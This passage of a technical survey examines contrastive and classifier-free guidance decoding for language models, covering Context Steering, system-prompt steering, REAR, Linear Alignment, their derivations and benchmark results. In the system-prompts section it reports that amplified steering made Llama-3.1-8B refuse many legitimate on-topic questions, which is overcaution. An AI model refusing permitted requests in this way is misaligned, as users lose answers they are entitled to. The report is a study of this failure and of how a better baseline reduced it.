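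At γ = 3, or s = 2, the guided answer won 75% of the comparisons on following the system prompt, the highest share among the six settings, and 52% on answering the request. Relevance to the request began to suffer at γ = 4. The 71 voters cast 611 votes, or about a hundred per setting if spread evenly, which gives a margin of error of eight or nine points. The preference for guidance is still clear, but its exact size and the best strength are less certain.

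Guidance needs two forward passes per token, and the same amount of computation could run a model twice as large. Sanchez and colleagues found no significant difference between the two options on five of the nine benchmarks, and each option did better on two of the other four. In the conference version of the paper, Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues (2024) report that two widely used software libraries, Hugging Face and llama.cpp, have adopted the method. However, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), systems that run large language models do not commonly use it.

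### Context Steering

He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, turned the same formula to personalization. Their context is usually a fact about the user, such as "I am a toddler", and leaves the model to work out what kind of answer would suit that person. They define an influence function, which is the difference between the model's outputs for a token with and without the context:

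F(v) = LLM(v given context and prompt) − LLM(v given prompt alone)

The steered output is LLM(v given context and prompt) + λ · F(v), so their λ is the strength s.

They also write the method as a formula for probabilities, but the exponent is wrong. The formula multiplies the probability without the context by (P with context / P without context)^λ. At λ = 0 this gives the model's probabilities without the context, whereas the update rule gives plain prompting, so the exponent should be 1 + λ. Anyone who programmed the printed formula and set λ to 1 would get plain prompting, with a probability of 0.15 for "like" in the blue-sky example instead of 0.37.

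In the main example, Llama-2-7B-Chat has to explain Newton's second law to a toddler. At λ = −1, with the context removed, the answer is a textbook explanation with F = ma. At 0 it turns chatty and calls the law a "super cool secret code". At 1 it opens with "WOWZA!" and giggling, and at 3 it addresses the "little TODDLER" and describes bouncing the child on a knee. The language gets simpler as λ rises, but much of the added effect is the model acting out a conversation with a toddler. The formula amplifies all the changes the context causes, not only the useful ones.

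In a second version, the context is "I got a D- in elementary school science". At higher strengths, the model adds reassurance and emojis. At λ = −3, it incorrectly calls Newton's second law "the law of torque" and explains rotation. In a separate test, He and colleagues found that a negative strength on "I am of low STEM proficiency" had a less visible effect than a positive strength on the opposite statement, so a negative strength on a description apparently isn't equivalent to a positive strength on its opposite.

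A study with people paired films with genres that did not match, such as *Blade Runner 2049* for someone who enjoys comedies. Fifteen participants each read the same 70 responses, generated at strengths from −1 to 3 and shown in shuffled order, and rated how personalized each one was from 1 to 5. Ratings rose with strength, with a Spearman correlation of 0.67, which measures how consistently two quantities rise together and equals 1 when their rankings match perfectly.

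The result shows that readers notice changes in λ. It is weaker evidence that they benefit from them, because the question was about personalization, not accuracy or usefulness. At λ = 0, the model warned that a comedy fan might not find the film very funny. At λ = 3, it praised the comic relief in Jared Leto's performance, which is more personal but probably worse advice. Part of the correlation also comes from including λ = −1, where the model wasn't given the genre.

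### Inferring the strength from a text

The formula can also be used to estimate which strength produced a finished text. A program computes the text's probability under each candidate strength, then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the candidates are −1, 0, 1 and 3, all equally likely beforehand. If the next word is "like", their probabilities become 3%, 10%, 26% and 60%. If it is "scattered", they become 39%, 33%, 23% and 4%. A single word is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over a text.

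He and colleagues used this to estimate how strongly a statement leans towards a given view. They advise subtracting an opposite context instead of an empty one. The context "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes any scientific text more probable, so against an empty baseline such text would seem to express low proficiency. Subtracting "I am of high STEM proficiency" removes the effect of the shared topic.

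They also held the strength fixed and searched for the context. The task was to pick a hateful tweet's unstated message from two or three candidates. Their method was right for 82% of tweets about Black people, 47% about immigrants and 60.5% about Muslims. Asking a language model directly gave 50%, 37% and 62%, and human labellers reached 88%, 64% and 63%. The strength was −0.5, weaker than plain prompting, so amplification can't explain the good result on tweets about Black people.

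### System prompts

Since 2025 several groups have applied the contrast to system prompts, which developers use to set an assistant's role and limits. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, combined guidance with the plausibility cutoff at α = 0.1. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and s = 0.5, the pass rate rose from 63.3% to 78.2% on conversations full of distracting material, and from 66.6% to 75.5% on precise formatting instructions. On a set of rule-following games, strengths up to 1 all changed the score by less than two points.

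Mu and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model to obey system prompts, finishing with DPO. After this training, guidance added about one point on each of the two tests where it had helped most. Amplification may compensate for a model's under-use of the description, and so helps little once training has fixed that. They find it surprising that guidance works at all, because it takes a model away from the conditions of its training. They suggest that it strengthens the model's existing mechanism for obeying system prompts.

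Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, kept a default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", in the baseline, so the contrast isolates how the requested character differs from the usual assistant. In their opening example, a model playing a six-year-old still gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

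The effect was largest where the request conflicted with the model's training. Qwen-2.5-14B, told to play a student who is weak at mathematics, still solved 91% of the problems under plain prompting but only 31.5% at s = 1. When told to play a strong student, it solved 92.5% under plain prompting and 90% at s = 1, so it had not simply lost its ability. The same model, asked to write like people of various ages, missed the target reading level by 3.4 school grades under plain prompting and by 2.1 at s = 1. Gains on formatting instructions were smaller. Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points at s = 1, but the scores in their results table give an average of about 3.

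Amplifying the change can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. When Llama-3.1-8B was restricted to one subject, it refused 18% of off-topic questions under plain prompting and 61% at s = 1, but its acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 99% to 73%. Dong and colleagues write that acceptance stays stable or rises, but their table shows that it fell for all five models at s = 1.

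A better baseline prompt largely fixed this. The new prompt replaced the default one and described an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. Llama-3.1-8B then refused 44% of off-topic questions and accepted 98% of legitimate ones at s = 1. At s = 3, it refused 63% and accepted 96%. The contrast had probably been amplifying a general tendency to refuse, and the new baseline narrowed it to the intended behaviour. *PromptCD* (2026) bases its whole method on such pairs, in which one prompt encourages a behaviour and the other discourages it. *SyRuP* (2026) adds the contrast to a separately learned reward, so it requires training.

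### Letting a judge set the strength

All these methods leave the choice of s to the user. *SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2026) automates it. The model first answers the question without the instruction, and GPT-4.1 scores the answer from 0 to 100. A formula converts the score into a factor a, which is 0 for a score of 100, about 0.46 for 50 and about 0.9 for 25. *SDA* then uses s = k · a in the strength formula, with k chosen by the user. It also lowers the temperature wherever p_0 and p_c differ greatly, which concentrates the probability on fewer tokens.

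On eight models, GPT-4.1 preferred SDA's answers to the original ones on helpfulness, with wins minus losses at 64.4% of comparisons after excluding gibberish. But the models produced the original answers without seeing the instruction, so this margin combines the effects of prompting and amplification, and the result doesn't show how much the strength setting contributed. GPT-4.1 was also the judge used to set the strength.

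The symbols in these papers are easy to confuse, since α is a strength in one and a cutoff in another.

| Work | Strength symbol | Value for plain prompting | In terms of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez and colleagues; Mu and colleagues | γ | 1 | 1 + s |
| He and colleagues | λ | 0 | s |
| Dong and colleagues | α | 0 | s |
| Xia and Deng | k · a | 0 | s |

### Single tokens and whole answers

The strength formula can also apply to a complete answer y, with the probabilities of whole answers in place of those of tokens:

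P_s(y) ∝ P_c(y) · (P_c(y) / P_0(y))^s

Sanchez and colleagues present steering token by token as equivalent to this, and it looks plausible, because the probability of an answer is the product of its steps. But the program has to rescale the probabilities at every step so that they sum to one. The number it divides by is

Z = Σ_v p_c(v) · (p_c(v) / p_0(v))^s

and Z depends on the text so far. It is large where the description strongly affects the next token and equals 1 where the description changes nothing. Different answers pass through different values of Z, so the divisions do not cancel.

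The difference shows up when an answer opens with "Light" or "Air", each with probability 0.5 with or without the description. After "Light", the description raises the probability of a childlike continuation from 0.1 to 0.5. After "Air", there is only one continuation.

| Answer | P_0 | P_c | Token by token, s = 1 | Whole answers, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Light", technical | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
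| "Light", childlike | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| "Air" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The token-by-token method does not favour "Light", because the log-ratio of the first word is zero. Reweighting whole answers favours "Light" because of the words that can follow it. The two methods agree at s = 0 and s = −1, where Z is always 1. At s = 0 the model may already choose an opening based on the description, since p_c reflects whatever planning the model does. Only the amplification added by the token-by-token method fails to account for later words.

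Exact reweighting is infeasible for all but very short texts. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) notes, for a related kind of guidance, that one token requires a sum over the N entries of the vocabulary, but a sequence of length L may require N^L terms. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of terms has 470 digits. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (2026) approaches the problem through the value of each possible token, which depends on the finished texts it could lead to. According to *Progress by Pieces* (2025), later analyses of image guidance showed that it does not in general sample from the reweighted distribution over whole images, although researchers had first assumed it did.

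Exact reweighting may not be better for users. Small log-ratios add up over hundreds of tokens, so the ratio for a whole answer can be enormous, and even a modest s could put nearly all the probability on a few extreme answers. Comparing a handful of finished answers is much easier, because a program can add up the log-ratios of the tokens in each one and rank the answers by the total without computing Z.

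## Treating the change as a reward

Ranking answers by their total log-ratio treats the log-ratio as a measure of quality. The justification is that the same ratio appears in the exact solution to the RLHF objective.

### From a reward to a distribution and back

For one question, with the sum running over all possible answers y, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

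Training approaches the best π by many small adjustments, but the best π also has a formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

To see that π* really is the best choice, put this expression for r(y) into the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, leaving

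β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest, which happens at π = π*.

With the equation for r(y), we can calculate the ideal distribution from the reward. We can also calculate the reward from the ideal distribution, up to the constant β · log Z. This constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it does not affect their ranking.

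For example, we can treat "scattered", "made" and "like" as complete answers with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 under the reference model. A judge gives "like" a reward of 1 and the others 0. With β = 1, the formula multiplies 0.05 by e, and after rescaling the ideal probabilities are 0.64, 0.23 and 0.13. With β = 0.5, which lets the model move further from the reference, they are 0.53, 0.19 and 0.28. The rewards can be recovered from the probabilities. For β = 1, the logs of the ratios of ideal to reference probabilities are −0.08, −0.08 and 0.92, and adding log Z, which is 0.08, gives the rewards of 0, 0 and 1.

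### The prompted model as a stand-in

Finding π* normally takes training. The decoding methods skip this step by using the model with the description in its prompt as a substitute for π*, and the same model without the description as π_ref:

estimated r(y) = β · log( P_c(y) / P_0(y) )

This reward is β times the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. It requires no human judgements or trained scorer. Luo and colleagues call it a prompt-derived surrogate reward. They state that the equation defines the surrogate exactly but does not recover the true reward.

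The substitution assumes that the prompted model already behaves as the ideal model for the preference. If it does not, the log-ratio is still a reward, but for whatever goal P_c is ideal for. Any two distributions that give every answer some probability define a reward this way. For example, if the model responds to "the user is a child" by talking about toddlers, the log-ratio rewards talking about toddlers.

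A failure is harmless when the model reacts in the right direction but too weakly, so that P_c is proportional to P_0 · exp(k·r/β) with k between 0 and 1. The log-ratio is then k·r/β plus a constant, which ranks answers exactly as the true reward does. This is the best case for amplification, because applying a strength of s = 1/k − 1 to whole answers reproduces π*. For example, a model that reacts at half strength needs s = 1.

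Amplification makes other failures worse, because it scales up any error in the log-ratio along with the useful part. In the earlier example, the description raised the probability of a stray fragment of computer code tenfold and that of "like" threefold. When the log-ratio is treated as a reward, the fragment therefore scores higher than "like", as if it were the better word for a child, and no choice of s corrects that.

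Even an accurate log-ratio may measure something other than what the user wants. For a whole answer, the Bayes' rule step behind classifier-free guidance gives

log( P_c(y) / P_0(y) ) = log P(c given y) − log P(c)

The reward is thus the amount by which reading the answer makes the description easier to guess. *CANDOR* (2026), which trains image generators with a similar log-ratio, interprets it as rewarding an image for how much more predictable the prompt makes it, however predictable it is in absolute terms. For the blue-sky question, the answer that most clearly reveals its intended reader gets the highest reward, but it may not be the answer that a child would understand best. This would explain why amplification made Llama-2 include giggling and address the "little TODDLER" in its explanation of Newton's second law.

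### An early test with opposite prompts

Using prompts as scorers predates the current decoding methods. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) describes "contrastive scoring", which compares an answer's probability under a prompt that asks for a quality with its probability under a prompt that asks for the opposite. The suggested advantage is that probabilities may reflect finer differences than a grade the model writes.

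Liu, Bai and colleagues tested such a score on harmlessness in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024). Their positive prompt described an AI bound by strict ethical guidelines, and their negative prompt described one that could generate anything. They generated one answer with each prompt, scored both answers by the log-ratio of their probabilities under the positive and negative prompts, and counted the higher-scoring answer as better. For comparison, they asked the models directly which answer was better. The table shows how often each method agreed with GPT-4.

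| Model and method | Answers generated by the model | Answers from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, asked directly | 55.5% | 51.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, log-ratio | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, asked directly | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama-2-13B, log-ratio | 81.6% | 54.4% |

Human judgements gave similar figures. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score works only on text the model has generated itself.

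Even the good results have a simpler, partial explanation. An answer sampled with the positive prompt is, on average, more probable under that prompt than under the negative one, whatever its quality. The log-ratio may mostly reflect which prompt produced which answer, and GPT-4 may usually prefer the answer from the ethical prompt. This can't explain everything, because GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's answer in 35% of pairs with a score between 0 and 10, and in 80% of those with a score above 30.

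### REAR: one reward for the question, one for the preference

In *REAR*, short for realignment reward, Zhang and colleagues use the log-ratio to choose among answers the model wrote with the preference in its prompt. Their opening example is a user who wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. A model will often suggest games anyway, but if it writes several answers, some may suggest studying with other people instead. The task is to pick one of those.

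They assume that the prompted model acts as if it were maximising a sum of two rewards:

r(y) = r_q(y) + a · r_p(y)

The reward r_q is for answering the question, and r_p is for meeting the preference. The weight the model gives the preference by default is a. *REAR* replaces a with a larger weight, λ·a.

Neither reward is directly observable, but the log-probabilities can replace both. Leaving out β and constants, the question reward is log P_0(y) and the combined reward is log P_c(y). The preference part, a · r_p(y), must then be the difference between them. Multiplying the difference by λ and adding the question reward back gives the score:

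S(y) = Σ_t [ (1 − λ) · log p_0(y_t) + λ · log p_c(y_t) ]

The sum runs over the tokens y_t of the answer, with each distribution conditioned on the text before that token.

Zhang and colleagues define the preference reward as whatever remains after subtracting the question reward, so a two-part split always exists. The proof that it exists is therefore less informative than it looks, because nothing guarantees that the remainder contains only the preference. If the description also makes the model more long-winded, that becomes part of the preference reward.

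The other step, treating log P_0 as a reward for answering the question, comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*. They prove that a model trained to predict text also solves inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of finding a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. Here the expert is whoever wrote the training text. The resulting reward for a whole answer is its log-probability, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The rewards for individual tokens contain extra terms for the value of the text so far, but these cancel when added up over a complete answer.

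Li and colleagues also show that when the recovered reward is used to compare two answers, the error in the predicted preference is at most H·ε/2 if the scaling factor is 1. Here H is the answer's length in tokens, and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability, measured against the expert. Since the error cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative for a 200-token answer only if ε is below 0.01. Every token's probability would then have to be within about 1% of the expert's, which no real model is likely to achieve.

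Their experiments are better evidence. They gave a model a description of one of four fields and scored each answer by the log-probability the model assigned it. On each field's test set, the scores identified the preferred answer most often when the description matched the field, with accuracy ranging from 63% for literature and art to 77% for academic questions. On business questions, however, the academic description did nearly as well as the business one, at 67% against 69%. They warn that a reward taken from a model's own predictions can reinforce its biases and factual errors.

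### Why a strength of 19 can work

Rearranging the score shows how it relates to the strength formula:

S(y) = log P_c(y) + (λ − 1) · [ log P_c(y) − log P_0(y) ]

So s = λ − 1, and S(y) is the logarithm of the strength formula applied to whole answers, without the rescaling constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. *REAR* uses λ = 20 by default, so s = 19. This is far above the strengths of 1 to 3 at which token-by-token steering already produced refusals, exaggeration and wrong answers.

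Choosing tokens directly would not work at s = 19. With the code fragment in the vocabulary, "like" would come up about once in 57 million draws, because the fragment would get nearly all the probability. The same could happen at every later step.

Best-of-N sampling limits the damage because the model writes all the candidates by plain prompting, and the score only determines which one is returned. With 16 candidates, no answer can become more than 16 times as likely as it was under plain prompting, whatever the value of λ. Once λ is very high, raising it further also has less and less effect, since the ranking approaches the order given by the log-ratios alone.

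Rare tokens still distort the score, but less severely. At λ = 20, the stray fragment would add about 37 to an answer's score and "like" about 19, though an answer of several hundred tokens has hundreds of other terms in its score. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) deals with the same long tail of improbable tokens when comparing two pretrained models. Unlike *REAR*, it weights each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities, which would make the value of "like" almost 90 times that of the fragment in the blue-sky example.

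Summing over tokens also makes the score depend on length. At λ = 1, the score is the answer's log-probability, which falls with every added token, so short answers have an advantage. At λ = 20, a token with probability 0.5 under p_0 raises the score if its log-ratio is above 0.035. Continuing in a mildly suitable style can therefore raise an answer's score. Luo and colleagues, who use similar sums in *MATO*, note that the totals can grow with length.

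### Best-of-16 and tree search

For best-of-N, the program samples 16 answers at a temperature of 1 with the preference in the prompt, saving each token's log p_c during generation. It then runs the model once over each finished answer without the preference to get log p_0 for every token, and returns the answer with the highest S(y). On one benchmark this took 2.8 seconds per question, 14 times as long as greedy decoding.

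The second procedure, diverse verifier tree search, applies the score to incomplete answers. The program keeps four partial answers and samples four continuations of each, up to the next line break. It scores the continuations, keeps four that combine high scores with variety, and repeats until the answers are complete. Zhang and colleagues chose these settings to match the computation of 16 samples, but the search took 9.6 seconds per question, more than three times as long as drawing the 16 samples.

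The theory fits tree search less well because the extra terms for the value of the text so far cancel only over a complete answer. Two partial answers that stop at different points each have a leftover term, which reflects how promising their continuations are. The score omits this term, so the search, like token-by-token steering, can undervalue an opening that would lead to a good answer.

### Results on preferences

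The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three benchmarks. PrefEval tests whether a model respects a preference that the user stated or implied earlier in the conversation, and it includes a multiple-choice part where the model picks the best of four responses. Multifaceted Bench scores answers on criteria written for each question, and Ping-Pong tests role-play over several turns. GPT-4.1 or another language model judged the answers, except on the multiple-choice part. The "self-judged" column is a control in which the program also samples 16 answers, but ranks them by how much more probable "Yes" is than "No" when the model is asked whether each one is a preferred response.

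| Benchmark | Greedy | Best of 16, self-judged | Best of 16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, explicit preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| PrefEval, implicit, multiple choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| PrefEval, implicit, written answers | 12.0 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Ping-Pong | 2.97 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

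On explicit preferences, best-of-16 with *REAR* gained 7.1 points over greedy decoding, while the self-judged version gained 2.0, so most of the gain did not come from having 16 answers to choose from. On Multifaceted Bench, having 16 answers explains much more of the gain, since *REAR* gained only 1.0 and 1.5 points and self-judging gained 0.8. *REAR* also scored higher than Amulet and Linear Alignment on all five tests, stayed ahead of greedy decoding in longer conversations, and beat a trained reward model on three of four tasks when both ranked sampled answers.

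Some of these scores come from values of λ other than 20. Tree search scored 77.7 with λ = 3 (s = 2) and 76.3 with λ = 20. The best-of-16 results on Ping-Pong and on written answers to implicit preferences used λ = 50. The Ping-Pong result for tree search used λ = 1, which removes the log-ratio from the score. That result shows a small benefit from searching for answers that are probable under plain prompting, but it isn't evidence for or against using the log-ratio as a reward.

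A check on held-out data suggests that the gains did not come from tuning λ. For PrefEval and Multifaceted Bench, Zhang and colleagues chose λ on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest. In seven of eight cases they chose the value they had already used, and in the eighth the test score differed by only 0.2 points.

They then repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with λ fixed at 20:

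| Benchmark | Greedy | Best of 16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, explicit preference | 74.6 | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| PrefEval, implicit, multiple choice | 76.4 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 73.5 | 74.3 | 74.6 |

These figures are stronger evidence for the method than the Qwen results because nobody adjusted λ for the model or the task. They show the same pattern, with clear gains on PrefEval and a gain of about one point on Multifaceted Bench.

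### Mathematics and images

The description does not have to express a personal taste. For mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues used one that instructed the model to act as a rigorous mathematician and double-check the result by another method. Across four test sets, two models and up to 64 samples, *REAR* generally did better than majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among the samples.

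The image experiment used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and a written preference for factual grounding and honest uncertainty. MMHal-Bench tests whether answers about a picture describe things that are not there. The hallucination rate was 28.1% with greedy decoding, 24.0% with self-judged best-of-N and 21.9% with *REAR*. On the benchmark's 96 questions, these rates correspond to 27, 23 and 21 faulty answers. *REAR*'s lead over self-judging is only two answers, which could easily be chance. Its lead was wider on the benchmark's overall score, at 84.2 against 80.2.

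### Does the log-ratio track the preference?

If the log-ratio measures how well an answer fits a description, an irrelevant description should not help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 16 samples.

| Description | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 74.6 |
| Rigorous mathematician who double-checks | 82.6 |
| "Solve this math problem step by step." | 81.8 |
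| Creative fiction writer | 74.8 |

The gain disappeared with the irrelevant description, while a plain one-line instruction did almost as well as the detailed one. This rules out the possibility that the score is higher for good answers whatever the description. It is weaker evidence that the log-ratio identifies careful mathematics, because changing the description also changed the 16 candidates, and a model told to write fiction may produce worse solutions. Scoring one fixed set of solutions with each description would separate the two effects.

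Luo and colleagues compared the log-ratio with judged quality more directly. For each answer, they added up the log-ratios for each of several preferences and had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately score how well the answer met each preference. They then checked whether the preferences with higher log-ratios also had higher scores.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B, judged by GPT-4o | Qwen3-0.6B, judged by Claude | Qwen3-8B, judged by GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B, judged by Claude |
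|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Best and worst correct | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Ranking accuracy measures agreement on the order of the preferences, and the next row measures agreement on which preference the answer met best and which it met worst. AUROC measures how well the log-ratio separates higher-rated preferences from lower-rated ones. It is the easiest to interpret because guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Values of 0.71 to 0.80 mean that the log-ratio is informative but often wrong. The larger model did better on AUROC and ranking accuracy with both judges, which is expected if the reward depends on how well the model understands the description.

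This test compares several preferences within one answer, whereas *REAR* compares several answers under one preference. The constant β · log Z is the same for every answer under a given preference, so it cancels in *REAR*'s ranking, but it varies between preferences and can distort the comparison here. For example, a chat model is polite anyway, so a request for politeness barely changes the probabilities. The log-ratio stays near zero even for an answer that a judge would give full marks for politeness. The log-ratio may therefore be more reliable for ranking answers than these figures suggest.

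Some evidence on ranking comes from PrefEval, where GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness separately from adherence to the preference. Zhang and colleagues used best-of-16, in which λ, the weight on the log-ratio, affects only which candidate the program picks. As they raised λ, the program picked answers that followed the preference more closely but were less helpful.

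## Three methods derived as optimisation: Linear Alignment, OPAD and Amulet

REAR applies the log-ratio to answers the model has already written, whereas Linear Alignment, OPAD and Amulet use the change from p_0 to p_c at every token, as classifier-free guidance and Context Steering do. Each of the three starts from an optimisation problem for the next-token distribution and solves it on paper, so a program only has to compute p_0 and p_c and apply a formula. The derivations look very different, but the formulas for OPAD and Amulet are the strength formula with particular values of s, and Linear Alignment's is close to it.

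### Linear Alignment: one step up a straight slope

Gao and colleagues start from an unknown function Q(µ), the value of the model's output µ to a user with a given preference. The output is a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. RLHF would learn this value from human judgements. Linear Alignment replaces it with a straight-line approximation around µ_β, the output before alignment:

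Q(µ) ≈ Q(µ_β) + g · (µ − µ_β)

Here g is the gradient, which also has one number per token, the rate at which the value changes as that token's entry increases. The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation, so it is accurate only near µ_β.

A straight slope has no top, so the problem needs a limit on how far µ may move. Gao and colleagues define a family of limits, and the simplest member keeps µ within a distance R of µ_β. The best output is then the point reached by walking straight uphill to the edge:

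µ* = µ_β + R · g / ‖g‖

Dividing g by its length ‖g‖ leaves only its direction, so R alone sets the size of the step. In the derivation, R depends on how much divergence the user permits. The printed formula for R inverts a fraction that appears correctly earlier in the derivation, so permitting more divergence would shorten the step. This error has no practical effect because Gao and colleagues choose the step size by hand instead of calculating R.

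### The direction of the step

The gradient is unknown too, because Q is. Gao and colleagues define it as the difference between the model's predictions under the wanted preference and its average predictions under all preferences. They then argue that averaging over all preferences is the same as stating none, which gives

g = p_c − p_0

This is a definition rather than a result, and it borrows from DPO the idea that a model's own probabilities can serve as a reward. The averaging argument also assumes that p_0 is a blend of the predictions for every kind of user, as in the toy model that mixed text for adults with text for children. An instruction-tuned model with a strong default style may not behave like one.

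As in self-debiasing, subtracting probabilities gives rare tokens little weight. The table adds the stray fragment of computer code to the blue-sky example.

| Token | p_0 | p_c | Probability difference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| made | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| like | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| code fragment | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 2.30 |

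Suppose a program takes one of the last two columns, scales it to length 1, multiplies it by a step size of 3 and adds it to the logits. With the probability difference, this step multiplies the probability of "like" by about 8 before rescaling and that of the fragment by 1.02. With the log-ratio, it multiplies "like" by 3.6 and the fragment by 15. Subtracting probabilities thus gives much of the protection of a plausibility cutoff without using one, but a rare word that suits a child perfectly gets no more of a boost than the code fragment.

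### Where the step starts

The pseudocode for Linear Alignment runs the model without the description to get µ_1 and with it to get µ_2. It then divides µ_2 − µ_1 by its length and updates the logits with the formula for µ*. The pseudocode doesn't specify whether µ_β is µ_1 or µ_2. The derivation defines µ_β as the original policy's output before alignment, which implies that it is µ_1, the output without the description.

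In the three-token example, the starting point makes a large difference. A step of size 1 from p_0 raises the probability of "like" from 0.05 to 0.15, the same as plain prompting. The same step from p_c raises it to 0.36.

The experiments suggest that the program starts from p_c. One experiment uses multiple-choice questions whose correct answer depends on a description of the user, so a model that hasn't seen the description should be right about a quarter of the time. Gao and colleagues plot accuracy against step size and describe a step size of 0 as normal inference. The chart's accuracy axis runs from about 68% to 76%, far above guessing, so the starting point almost certainly includes the description.

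The units are also unclear, since the paper uses µ for both the output distribution and the output logits. If the program scaled the difference between logits to length 1, it could hardly produce the reported gains. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens whose logits typically shift by half a unit, the difference has a length of about 87, so a step of size 3 amounts to a strength of about 0.03. The program probably either uses probabilities or skips the scaling. If it adds the unscaled logit difference to the logits of p_c, Linear Alignment is the strength formula, with s equal to the step size.

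Scaling also causes trouble where the description is irrelevant, because it gives every step the same length however little the description changes the probabilities. Suppose the model is completing "unic" to "unicorn", and the description lowers the probability of the right ending from 0.990 to 0.989. The direction has length 1 after scaling, so a step of size 3 cuts the probability to 0.56, whereas the strength formula at s = 3 would leave it at 0.985. Zhu and colleagues raise a related objection, that the straight-line approximation works only if the description changes the output slightly. A step that multiplies one token's probability by 8 seems too large to meet that condition.

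### Results for Linear Alignment

To test general helpfulness, Gao and colleagues used Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness (HH-RLHF) and the long description condensed from GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4 Turbo compared answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. On Vicuna-7B, Linear Alignment beat the unchanged model, which was given no description, in 41% of comparisons and lost in 19%. Plain preference prompting won 31% and lost 16% against the same baseline. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Linear Alignment won 37% and lost 18%, while prompting won 28% and lost 17%.

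Linear Alignment's margin was 22 points on Vicuna and 19 on Mistral, compared with 15 and 11 for plain prompting. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the description, and amplification added 7 or 8 points. The paper doesn't compare Linear Alignment with plain prompting directly. It also gives three different results for Linear Alignment on Mistral, with margins from 13 to 19 points, so the 8-point advantage over prompting is not very reliable. Human evaluators, voting in groups of three, gave results close to GPT-4's.

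The second test uses a dataset that Gao and colleagues built for it, with 536 questions on technology, daily life, careers, health and diet. They started from 60 real queries, had GPT-4 write more in the same format, and removed near-duplicates. Each question has four user descriptions and one answer suited to each user. For a question about a quick morning workout, the users include a yoga enthusiast and a busy professional who wants high-intensity training. The model receives one of the four descriptions and has to pick the answer suited to that user.

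| Model | Plain prompting | Linear Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 57.1% | 67.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| ChatGPT | 76.6% | – |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | – |

These gains are large, and this time the comparison is with a model that has the description in its prompt. But choosing a letter suits the method, because there is only one token to steer, the plausible candidates are the four letters, and errors can't build up over a long answer. Many models also favour a certain letter, or the answer with the broadest appeal, whoever is asking, and subtracting the prediction without the description removes some of that bias. The test shows that the change from p_0 to p_c contains information about the user that plain prompting doesn't use, but it doesn't show that the model writes better answers.

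Gao and colleagues note that the two RLHF-trained Llama-2 chat models gained the least. They suggest that heavy training on general helpfulness and harmlessness weakens a model's grasp of individual preferences. Later results from Zhang and colleagues don't fit this explanation well. In their tests for *Amulet*, Linear Alignment improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another RLHF-trained model, at least as much as Mistral.

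Gao and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks with the helpfulness description in place, to check for side effects. Most multiple-choice scores moved by less than two points, but scores changed more on tests where the model had to write its answer. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, Mistral fell from 51.1 to 41.7 and Vicuna from 22.8 to 17.5. The description asks for background information and explanations, which could easily lower scores on a test that rewards short, exact answers. Vicuna's score on a small set of programming problems doubled from 7.3 to 14.6. Gao and colleagues say the variation occurs mainly in the multiple-choice tests, but their figures show the opposite.

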